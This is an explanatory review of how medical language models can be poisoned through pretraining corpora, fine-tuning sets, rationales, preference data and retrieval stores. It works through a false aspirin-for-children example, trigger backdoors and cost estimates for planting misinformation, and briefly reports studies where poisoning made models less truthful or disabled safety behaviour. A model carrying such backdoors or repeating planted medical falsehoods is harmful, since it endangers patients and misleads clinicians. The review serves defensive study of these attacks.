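# Where a medical language model can be poisoned: pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning and retrieval compared

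## How a medical language model is built and what poisoning it means

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the data that a machine-learning model learns from or looks up. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US government reference on attacks against AI systems, date the first examples to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In 2017 researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in an image training set, and the classifier trained on those images misread signs with the sticker. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count that as the first poisoning of a deep neural network.

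A medical language model is a large language model (LLM) that developers have adapted for medical work. An LLM is a program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists note-writing, emergency triage and simulated teaching cases among the uses of medical models. Few developers can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most adapt an existing one, and privacy rules push hospitals towards open models that they can run on their own machines. The finished system therefore depends on text from many sources, including web authors, journals, the people who compiled the training questions and the staff who maintain the hospital's document store.

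### One fact on its way through the pipeline

Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children who have had flu or chickenpox. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, give this as an example of a fact an attacker might want to falsify. The false version can enter a medical model through pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning or retrieval.

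In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers a very large amount of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model's association between aspirin and Reye's syndrome, for example, builds up from paediatric reviews, package leaflets, parenting sites and some forum posts that get it wrong, rather than from a record that someone entered. There is too much text for people to read it all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion weights.

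According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 paper by Alber, Yang and colleagues, PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts supply most of the medical concepts in The Pile, a public pretraining collection. Terms for depression, stroke and blood pressure appear most often, and names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A model trained on The Pile therefore probably learns a fact about a single drug from much less text than a fact about hypertension.

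A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example questions with the desired answers. For example, a question might ask which medicine parents should avoid giving a feverish six-year-old with chickenpox, with "aspirin" as the answer. SFT adjusts the model's weights just as pretraining does, but on far less data. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, note that hospitals seldom have enough clinical text for pretraining, which makes SFT a popular way to build a medical model. Their fine-tuning sets contained from several hundred to a few thousand items.

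Adjusting every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of weights *W*, LoRA trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then computes with *W* + *s*·*BA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, which Xie and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. These two tables form an adapter, which acts on every answer the model gives. Xie and colleagues ran all their poisoning experiments through such adapters.

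Many fine-tuning items also contain a rationale, a written explanation that leads from the question to its answer. For the aspirin item, the rationale would be that the drug, taken during or after certain viral infections, is associated with an illness that damages the liver and brain. The model learns to predict the rationale as well as the answer, so a two-sentence rationale provides many more tokens to learn from than a single option letter. Writing rationales by hand is slow, so developers often have another model generate them. Xie and colleagues used GLM-4.6, a Chinese LLM, to answer and explain examination questions at three depths of reasoning, and kept the responses that reached the correct answer. This type of filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps faulty explanations that end on the right option.

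The last route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and uses them to answer it. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and pastes them into the model's input. In this route, the aspirin fact is a paragraph in the hospital's paediatric guideline.

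Pretraining, SFT and training on rationales all change the model's weights, as does the further training on human ratings that some developers add, but RAG does not. If the guideline paragraph is false, the hospital can delete it, and the system will then retrieve from what remains in the store. Deleting a false training item after training doesn't change the model, so the developer has to retrain on clean data or return to an earlier version, though with LoRA it may be enough to discard the adapter. A RAG system can log the passage used for an answer, whereas an answer doesn't show which training items shaped it.

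### What counts as poisoning

Published definitions of poisoning require intent. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the deliberate injection of crafted samples into a training set. That excludes honest errors, such as an outdated guideline, a mistyped answer key or a generated rationale that nobody verified. Xie and colleagues regard most fine-tuning data from hospitals as prone to mistakes, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. An honest mistake and a planted one with the same wording have the same effect on the weights. The distinction matters more for inspection, because honest mistakes tend to scatter, whereas an attacker can concentrate false items on one topic, keep them consistent with one another and write them to survive review. A low error rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence that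 no one has poisoned the set.

An attacker can edit a model's weights directly, without false data. Han and colleagues changed chosen facts in finished models by recalculating part of a single layer, roughly 1% of the weights, and they describe the method as distinct from data poisoning. Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" for a broader group of attacks, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Even a flawless record of the training data doesn't protect a hospital that downloads an open model from someone who changed the weights after training.

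Malicious instructions from a user alter the input to one conversation but leave the model unchanged for everyone else. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used the same patient notes to compare a malicious prompt with fine-tuning on the harmful answers that prompt had produced. Both led to similar bad advice. Someone investigating a harmful recommendation would need the prompt log to tell which attack had caused it.

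Researchers agree less on what to call planting documents in a retrieval source. Goh and colleagues limit data poisoning to training data, including the data used for embedding (converting text into numbers). Vassilev and colleagues also place poisoning in the training stage. They treat tampering with documents that a model will read later as a separate capability, which they connect with indirect prompt injection, where commands are hidden in outside material. They make this connection because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a document can carry either. But a forged guideline that recommends aspirin for children contains no command and misleads by supplying false evidence, which is why the wider definition of data poisoning also covers retrieval sources.

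### The threat model

Whether an attack is plausible depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model describes this in five parts: the attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and budget, and the checks the attack must pass. Vassilev and colleagues organise attacks by the first three. The last two correspond to what Fendley and colleagues measure as efficiency and stealthiness. The example below is hypothetical.

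| Part | What it specifies | Example: a hospital's paediatric assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The change the attacker wants in the output | The assistant recommends aspirin for feverish children |
| Access | The data or components the attacker can alter | A contractor supplies items for the fine-tuning set and can alter nothing else |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model, data and defences | The contractor knows the item format but not the base model |
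| Budget | How many items the attacker can plant, and at what cost | 100 items in a set of 2,000 |
| Checks to be passed | The inspections the attack must survive | A clinician reads 50 random items; overall exam accuracy must hold steady |

Poisoning attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. White-box experiments are useful for finding the worst case, but they overstate the danger from the contractor in the table.

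The last two rows need to be read together. If 100 of 2,000 items are poisoned, a random sample of 50 contains at least one poisoned item about 93% of the time. If only ten are poisoned, it does so about 22% of the time. These are upper limits on detection, because the clinician must also recognise a fluent explanation as false. Calling an attack "stealthy" tells the reader little unless the check it evades is named. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use the word both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small fraction of the data.

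### Measures and benchmarks

The simplest measure compares accuracy on the targeted topic with accuracy on everything else. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs to lower accuracy on the topic without lowering it elsewhere. Xie and colleagues, who targeted fever, sorted test questions by whether the Chinese word for fever appeared anywhere in them, which gave 183 fever questions and 3,243 others. This sorting is rough because a question can mention fever only in a wrong option, and one that never uses the word can depend on closely related medicine. Results on small topic sets are also noisy. At an accuracy near 80%, sampling error is about six percentage points either way on the 183 fever questions, compared with less than one and a half on the others. The same unmodified model scored 79.8% on the fever questions in one run and 77.6% in another that used a different pair of graphics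 processors.

Fine-tuning can erase a model's earlier knowledge even when every training item is correct, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A fall in accuracy after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the data was poisoned. A sound experiment compares the poisoned model with both the original and a model fine-tuned on clean data of similar size and style.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it depends on which cases are in the denominator. Yang and colleagues count cases in which the original model gave a positive recommendation and the attack changed it. Suppose the original model recommends vaccination for 180 of 200 patients, and the poisoned model drops the recommendation for 90 of those 180. The attack success rate is 50%, while the overall recommendation rate falls from 90% to 45%, provided the other 20 answers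 stay the same. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Measuring one requires the success rate both with and without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100% with the trigger.

Poison count is the number of poisoned items in a dataset, and poison ratio is their share of it, *p*/(*p* + *c*) for *p* poisoned and *c* clean items. To vary the two separately, Xie and colleagues mixed 125 poisoned items with 1,300 correct ones (8.8%), the same 125 with 2,600 (4.6%), and 63 with 650, which returns the ratio to 8.8% with about half the count. Adding clean data weakens an attack if its success depends on the ratio, but not if it depends on the count alone. Which of these holds appears to vary with the type of attack.

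Comparisons also need matching units. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a 2026 review, compares 250 to 500 poisoned samples with datasets of 1 million to 100 million tokens, but the poisoned share can't be calculated without knowing how long the samples were. Very small percentages can also mislead, since 0.001% of a trillion tokens is still ten million tokens. The ratio is least informative in retrieval, because the system may pass only a handful of passages to the model, and one of those can come from the only false document among a million.

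Studies in this area often use three public question sets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. MedMCQA contains four-option questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance examinations. PubMedQA contains research questions that the model must answer yes, no or maybe using the abstract of a published paper.

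Scores on these sets do not measure clinical harm. Goh and colleagues observe that examination-style questions mainly test recall, while clinical work requires reasoning through a case as it develops. A model could lose several points on questions about the history of a diagnosis without endangering anyone, or keep its score while recommending aspirin for a child who should not take it. Yang and colleagues came closer to practice by using real patient notes and recording whether the model discouraged vaccination, proposed dangerous drug combinations or recommended unnecessary scans. Their results still measure only the model's advice, and whether a patient is harmed also depends on the clinician or parent who reads it.

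## How to classify a poisoning attack

An assistant that recommends aspirin for a child with chickenpox may have learned the error from web pages or fine-tuning examples, or it may be repeating a guideline it just retrieved. The advice reads the same in each case, but a useful classification distinguishes the cases because they differ in who could have planted the error, which check would have caught it and how the hospital can remove it.

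### A taxonomy made for medical models

In February 2026 Xie and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts poisoning attacks on medical models into four groups: attacks on pretraining, attacks on retrieval, backdoors in fine-tuning, and direct corruption of the model's reasoning. Their pretraining example is the work of Alber and colleagues, who planted medical misinformation in The Pile. For retrieval, they cite Zuo and colleagues (2025), who inserted adversarial pairs of images and text into the sources of a system that handles both. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who contaminated a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts, such as which drug treats which disease) with malicious abstracts written by LLMs. The clearest backdoor example comes from Lyu and colleagues (2025), who added short letter strings to the input of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The reasoning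 group contains rationale poisoning, which Xie and colleagues introduced.

Backdoors differ from corrupted reasoning in what the training changes. A backdoor creates a new link between a trigger and a response, while corrupted reasoning damages links the model already has, such as those between fever and its causes. Correct training items about fever therefore compete with false rationales about fever, but they have little effect on a backdoor whose trigger is a letter string that appears nowhere else in the data.

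The four groups answer two different questions, however. Pretraining and retrieval are entry points. Reasoning is a target, which an attacker can reach through more than one entry point, and a fine-tuning backdoor combines an entry point with a target. Three attacks that Xie and colleagues discuss in the same paper fit badly as a result:

- Knowledge overwriting enters through the fine-tuning set, but it uses no trigger and contains no reasoning, so it belongs to none of the four groups.
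- Souly and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.
- Gao and colleagues (2024) used a single fine-tuning example to make a model exceed its limit on output length. Xie and colleagues discuss this alongside attacks on reasoning, although it disables a limit and teaches no false inference.

### Entry point and target as separate questions

In the grid below, each row is an entry point, each column is a target, and each cell describes what the attacker would plant. The grid includes preference and reward data, the ratings or scores that developers use to train a model towards better answers. Xie and colleagues leave these data out of their taxonomy.

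| Entry point | Stored knowledge | Behaviour set off by a trigger | Reasoning | Evidence in front of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Articles or web pages that state a false fact | Pages that pair a trigger with a chosen continuation | Published explanations with faulty arguments | None |
| Fine-tuning set | Questions with wrong answers and no rationale | Questions containing a trigger, with harmful answers | Wrong answers with plausible false rationales | None |
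| Preference or reward data | Ratings that favour a false claim | Ratings that favour harmful answers when a trigger is present | Ratings that favour badly argued answers | None |
| Retrieval source | None | A passage that the search step favours only when the question contains a trigger | A worked case with a faulty argument | A false guideline, abstract or database link |

A filled cell means only that the attack is conceivable. Four cells are empty because training adds no document to the model's input and retrieval does not change the model's stored knowledge.

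The trigger column covers two mechanisms, since a trigger acts through the language model's weights in the three training rows and on the search in the retrieval row. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a planted passage ranks highly only when the question matches a signal the attacker chose. Such a passage is not strictly a backdoor, because nobody has trained anything into a model.

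### Four questions for placing an attack

An assessor can place most attacks by answering four questions in order:

1. Do any weights change, and if so, in which model?
2. At which training step did the poison enter?
3. Does the harmful output need a trigger?
4. What is false in the planted item: the answer, the rationale, the rating or the evidence?

The repair depends on whether the attack changed a model's weights. The classification should specify which model, because a RAG system usually contains two, the language model and the embedding model used for search. Xu and colleagues list attacks that implant a trigger while someone fine-tunes the embedding model. These attacks leave the language model's weights unchanged, but if the hospital deletes the planted passages, the search will still favour new ones that carry the right signal.

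The training step narrows down who had access. Anyone who can publish online may reach a pretraining corpus. Vassilev and colleagues describe another route, which exploits the fact that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy domains on that list and replace their content. Publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that lets developers confirm their download matches the original.

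A fine-tuning set is smaller than a pretraining set, and its contributors are easier to identify unless the hospital builds on public data. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists popular collections of worked reasoning, including a medical one with 90,000 items and about 6,000 downloads a month. A team that uses such a collection relies on contributors it has never dealt with.

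Whether an attack has a trigger can be hard to decide, because some researchers use a whole topic as the trigger instead of a string of characters. Xie and colleagues targeted questions about fever, so "fever" could be called a trigger. A workable rule is to check whether the suspected trigger can be removed without changing the clinical problem. An attack that depends on a stray string of letters is a backdoor, because the patient's case is the same without the string. Removing the fever from a question about a feverish child changes the case, so fever is not a trigger under this rule. The rule is less clear when the topic is real but the response has nothing to do with it, such as an advertisement in every answer about fever. An assessor should record that as a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, because testers would have to try many topics to find it.

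Who can catch a poisoned item depends on what is false in it. A clerk with the official answer key can find a wrong answer. Finding a false rationale takes a clinician who reads the argument, and checking a retrieved document takes someone who can compare it with its stated source. In the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, an item may contain nothing false. They left the questions, the core logic and the final answers intact and added extra content to the reasoning. A model trained on chemistry items altered this way gave biased recommendations about online privacy. To catch such an item, a reviewer has to check whether each step of the rationale is relevant to the question.

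### Eight studies placed on the grid

| Study | Planted material | Entry point | Target | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues (2025) | Medical misinformation in well-written text | Pretraining corpus | Stored knowledge | No |
| Souly and colleagues (2025) | Items that link a trigger to a response | Pretraining corpus; fine-tuning set | Triggered behaviour | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues (2025) | Hospital cases with added letter strings | Fine-tuning set | Triggered behaviour | Yes |
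| Yang and colleagues (2025), fine-tuning part | Harmful advice on patient notes | Fine-tuning set | Stored knowledge (nearest fit) | See below |
| Xie and colleagues, knowledge overwriting | Wrong answers or altered medical terms | Fine-tuning set | Stored knowledge | No |
| Xie and colleagues, rationale poisoning | Wrong answers with false rationales | Fine-tuning set | Reasoning | No |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Extra content in rationales with correct answers | Fine-tuning set | Reasoning | No |
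| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Malicious abstracts that feed a knowledge graph | Retrieval source | Evidence | No |
| Zuo and colleagues (2025) | Adversarial pairs of images and text | Retrieval source | Evidence | No |

The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues includes a prompt attack and a fine-tuning attack, and its classification can depend on which one the reader has in mind. Xie and colleagues put the study near the backdoors because it relies on an openly malicious sentence in the prompt, but that sentence belongs to the prompt attack. The fine-tuning attack trains the harmful answers into the weights, and whether it counts as a backdoor depends on how the model responds without that sentence. If the model still gives the harmful advice, the attack has no trigger and its nearest target is stored knowledge, though "discourage vaccination" is closer to a policy than to a fact.

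An attack can also combine a trigger with corrupted reasoning, in which case it belongs in two columns. Chaudhari and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attacker's training items contained a trigger, a coherent but flawed chain of reasoning and a wrong answer. The trigger determines when the model follows the flawed reasoning, so a tester needs both an input that contains the trigger and someone to read the model's explanation.

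### Attacks that cross the grid

Suppose someone gets a fabricated abstract on aspirin and chickenpox into PubMed. A hospital's search index may hold it within days, and a developer may later include it in a pretraining corpus. The hospital should record this one attack as two exposures, one to false knowledge stored in the model and one to false evidence retrieved from the index. Removing the abstract from the index ends only the second exposure. If the hospital also runs a knowledge graph, a third copy of the false claim may remain there, as a link that software extracted before the abstract was deleted.

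A tester can find out which copy is responsible by asking the same question with retrieval switched off. If the aspirin advice disappears, it probably came from the retrieved document. If it stays, the weights are producing it, but that alone doesn't prove poisoning, since the model may be weak in paediatrics generally. Comparing it with a model whose training data predates the abstract would help to tell poisoning from general weakness.

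A false chain of reasoning can also reach the model while it is answering a question. Many applications put a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model imitates them. Chaudhari and colleagues call attacks on these examples test-time poisoning, as distinct from poisoning during training. They point out that the attacker has to intervene while the system is running, by intercepting the user's input, controlling the standing instructions or inserting the examples. Zhao and colleagues also count false examples in the input as poisoning. They note that the weights stay unchanged, so defences that look for changes in the model may miss the attack.

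On the definition used here, the place where the chain was stored decides the matter:

- If the system fetches worked cases from a library, a false case in that library is data poisoning, with a retrieval source as the entry point and reasoning as the target.
- If a user types the false chain into a single conversation, it is a prompt attack and ends with the conversation.
- If the developer has written fixed examples into the application, they are neither training data nor retrieved documents. A false one still affects every user, so an assessor should review the fixed examples as carefully as the document store.

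Attacks on assistants that keep a memory of past cases are harder to classify, because text from a single conversation can become part of the library the assistant searches later. In their survey, Xu and colleagues group attacks on such memory with document poisoning, because a planted record can influence later retrieval, planning and actions. In a hospital, anyone whose conversations the assistant saves may therefore be able to write to one of its retrieval sources.

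### Preference and reward data

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train the model further on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers is best. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. Medical developers use both methods. Xie and colleagues mention ChiMed-GPT, a Chinese medical model that went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and a 2025 study by Savage and colleagues in which DPO improved performance on complex medical tasks beyond what supervised fine-tuning achieved.

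A preference item typically contains a question, two answers and a vote. One of the answers may well be bad, because the model learns from the contrast. A reviewer who searches the set for false medical statements will find them in honest data too, and the poison may be only in the vote. To detect it, someone has to judge the answers again and compare the new judgments with the recorded votes. Mismatches can also come from honest disagreement, since parents who rate a chatbot may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

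Developers can train a model to reason by letting it write its own chains of reasoning and rewarding those that reach the answer in a key, so reward data need not come from people. If the key is wrong, the training favours any argument that ends on the wrong option. An attacker can therefore corrupt the reasoning without writing any rationales, and the only error a reviewer would find in the supplied text would be the wrong answer letter.

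The experiments that Zhao and colleagues had reviewed by 2025 suggest that this entry point deserves its own row in the grid. In one, a small amount of poisoned preference data made models less helpful, less harmless and less truthful. In another, subtle changes to RLHF data made models more susceptible to prompt injection. A third planted a backdoor that switched off a model's safety behaviour, and larger models were not inherently more resistant. These were general-purpose models, so applying the results to a medical assistant is an inference. A general loss of truthfulness fits none of the grid's four targets well, so an assessor should describe it in words instead of assigning it to a column.

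The entry point also affects who can tamper with the data. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers may deliberately gather RLHF data from many people. If a hospital lets staff or patients rate answers and later trains on the ratings, anyone who can rate an answer can add to the training data.

### How general security taxonomies divide the same attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers training-data poisoning under supply-chain attacks, along with poisoned models from third parties. But it puts the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base under indirect prompt injection.

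That division can leave a gap if a hospital assigns work by heading. Vassilev and colleagues list defences against indirect prompt injection that include filtering instructions out of outside documents, marking untrusted text and training models to give it less authority. These defences all target commands, so a forged guideline that contains no command could pass through them. The hospital also needs to check whether its documents are genuine and correct.

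However, they also list attackers' goals, which the grid omits. These include integrity violations, where the system produces what the attacker wants, and availability attacks, where legitimate users can't get a proper answer. A planted document might make an assistant refuse all questions about a drug without stating anything false, and a test that only counts wrong answers could miss this. An assessor should therefore note the goal beside the grid cell. Anyone who copies the taxonomy's attack identifiers into a risk register should also know that NIST has flagged an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index of identifiers.

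Security teams are more likely to know the top-ten list for LLM applications from OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, which updated the list in August. It has separate entries for "data and model poisoning", "vector and embedding weaknesses", supply-chain risks and misinformation, according to SC Media. The security vendor Invicti reports that the poisoning entry has moved from fourth place to fifth and now covers the subversion of fine-tuning. The vector entry was added in the 2025 edition because the community had asked for guidance on securing RAG, according to that edition's introduction as quoted by IronCore Labs, another vendor.

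Judging by the titles of the OWASP entries, one person could file a false guideline under poisoning because of its cause, and another could file it under misinformation because of its effect. A hospital that counts incidents by entry should decide beforehand which entry to use in such cases. The ranking covers all kinds of LLM applications, so fifth place is weak evidence of how exposed a particular medical system is.

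Other schemes are designed for different readers. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI agents, groups retrieval poisoning with attacks on systems and privacy and puts model poisoning in another category. In healthcare, Goh and colleagues organize theirs by stage of the deployment life cycle, which suits a hospital that wants to assign each check to a project phase. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* compares types of AI system, which is more useful for an inventory that includes image classifiers as well as language models.

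The survey by Xu and colleagues is the most detailed on retrieval and excludes almost everything else. They include an attack only if outside knowledge carries it, opens a path that a model without retrieval would lack, or makes the threat markedly worse. A system could pass every test for these attacks and still have a poisoned fine-tuning set. They classify each attack by the stage it acts on, its objective and its "target", meaning the range of questions affected. Some attackers choose exact questions in advance, while others aim at any future question on a topic.

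The broader aim is more realistic for an attack on a hospital, because an attacker seldom knows how a parent will phrase a question. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 had this broader scope (which also includes extracting unknown documents from a store), compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies. If a vendor says it has tested a defence against poisoning, the buyer should therefore ask whether the testers fixed the questions beforehand. The survey also contains 42 papers on planting material before retrieval, but only 4 on defences that act at the same point, such as checking where a document came from. Xu and colleagues used expert judgement to choose most of the surveyed papers from 552 eligible ones, so the exact proportions may partly reflect their choices, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 31 to 2.

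## False medical knowledge in pretraining data

Someone who wants future models to recommend aspirin for children with chickenpox could publish false articles on the open web and wait for a crawler to collect them. The attacker needs no access to the developer's data, code or weights, but can't choose which model is trained on the articles, or when, and can only find out by questioning models released later.

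NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the main medical study of this attack, describes a variant in which the false article is hidden in a part of the page that browsers don't display. Visitors won't see it, but a crawler may still store the text.

### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Most planted text never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

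P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The second is the share of comments that remained after software converted the pages to plain text. The third is the share of those pages that passed the filters for form, language and quality used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. An attacker would have to try about 750 pages for each one that enters the corpus. Even so, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

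The estimate is limited because Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, which avoided live websites' defences against automated posting. Commercial developers may also filter differently. Graf and colleagues ruled out advertisements as a route because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads. Developers can reduce the risk by stripping comments during extraction, or by flagging user text that appears between two crawls of the same page.

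### The experiment on The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the 2025 paper by Alber and colleagues, starts with the false text already in the corpus. The researchers first rated the 22 parts of The Pile on whether an outsider could get misinformation into each part if someone compiled it again today. They rated seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles, because nobody reviews contributions to them in a structured way. They rated the other 15 as stable, including the two PubMed collections. According to Amplyfi, a market-intelligence vendor, the vulnerable parts contain 27.4% of The Pile's medical concepts.

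These ratings are judgements, and the one for Wikipedia is debatable. Alber and colleagues called Wikipedia stable because its editors police it, but conceded that a well-timed edit could get into a copy of the site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

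Alber and colleagues chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appear over 14 million times in The Pile, according to the technology news site TechSpot. The team had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 5,000 false articles for each topic they attacked, and 50,000 per field. This implies that they attacked ten topics in each field and left the other ten as controls.

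Alber and colleagues then trained one clean and six poisoned models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. In the poisoned models, false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. Even 0.5% is a heavy dose, about 157 million tokens. Since 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens contain only 30 million, each article appears about five times in training. For lower doses, the researchers used vaccine misinformation and larger models, with 4 billion weights and 104.7 billion training tokens. They did not attack GPT-4 or Llama 2, although NYU Langone's summary names both as targets.

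To measure harm, the researchers gave the models short openings to continue, such as the name of a topic followed by "treatment" or "risks". Reviewers then read hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning that the reviewers didn't know which model had produced each passage. This measure is closer to practice than an exam score, but completing an unfinished sentence is still different from answering a parent's question.

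At the heavy doses, the poisoned models produced more harmful text on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on medical topics the researchers had not attacked. The smallest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of training tokens. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the main result, that one million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

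That 4.8% almost certainly means percentage points. TechSpot puts the share of answers with incorrect information at this dose at over 7%. If both figures measure the same thing, a relative increase of 4.8% would be about a third of a percentage point, which a review of several hundred passages could not detect. With a rise of 4.8 percentage points, the clean model's rate was probably between 2% and 3%. The poisoned model still gave harmless answers more than nine times out of ten, so Tangermann's headline is too strong in calling the whole model "compromised". But a rise of nearly five points would matter for a vaccine question that thousands of parents ask. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

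Alber and colleagues tried to repair the models after training by putting an instruction to follow the best medical evidence before each prompt, supplying related abstracts from a store of 23.5 million, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output, whereas a screen that compared the output with a medical knowledge graph caught 91.9% of it. The failures are only limited evidence against these repairs. The first two were tested on the model with the 0.001% dose, where poisoning had added fewer than five points of harm, so the tests could easily have missed a repair that removed half of it. None of the models had learned to follow instructions, and Alber and colleagues note that results may differ for models that have.

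The US$5 covers only writing the text. Placing it is harder, at least through comments. Graf and colleagues used comments averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so placing a million tokens would take about 20,000 surviving comments, which would require about 15 million attempts. An attacker who hosts whole articles would need far fewer pages, but nobody has measured what share of such pages survives the filters.

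### Count against ratio in backdoors

Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, at a cost of under US$100. This assumes that the attacker has to keep the poison ratio constant as the corpus grows. If the count matters instead, the original 2,000 articles might be enough. The table shows how far the two assumptions diverge, using articles of 600 tokens. (The published figure of 40,000 corresponds to articles of 500 tokens.)

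| Training corpus | 0.001% in tokens | 0.001% in articles | Ratio if the attacker plants 2,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4 billion tokens | 314,000 | about 520 | 0.004% |
| 104.7 billion tokens | 1.05 million | about 1,700 | 0.001% |
| 2 trillion tokens | 20 million | about 33,000 | 0.00006% |
| 11 trillion tokens | 110 million | about 180,000 | 0.00001% |

Souly and colleagues tested this question for backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At each of four sizes, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.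 They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise above 50 as a working backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A 22-fold fall in the poisoned share of the training tokens therefore made no clear difference.

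A second experiment used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poison ratio between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned items the model had seen. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success rate.

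Later work shows that the number of poisoned examples needed is not always constant. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer in German when the user was called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, one 8-billion-parameter model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. At a fixed batch size, adding clean data to 500 poisoned examples weakened the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example each. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Dilution therefore seems to protect a model mainly when the attacker is close to the minimum number, and a defender rarely knows how close the attacker is.

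Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They studied only a few simple behaviours, none of them medical.

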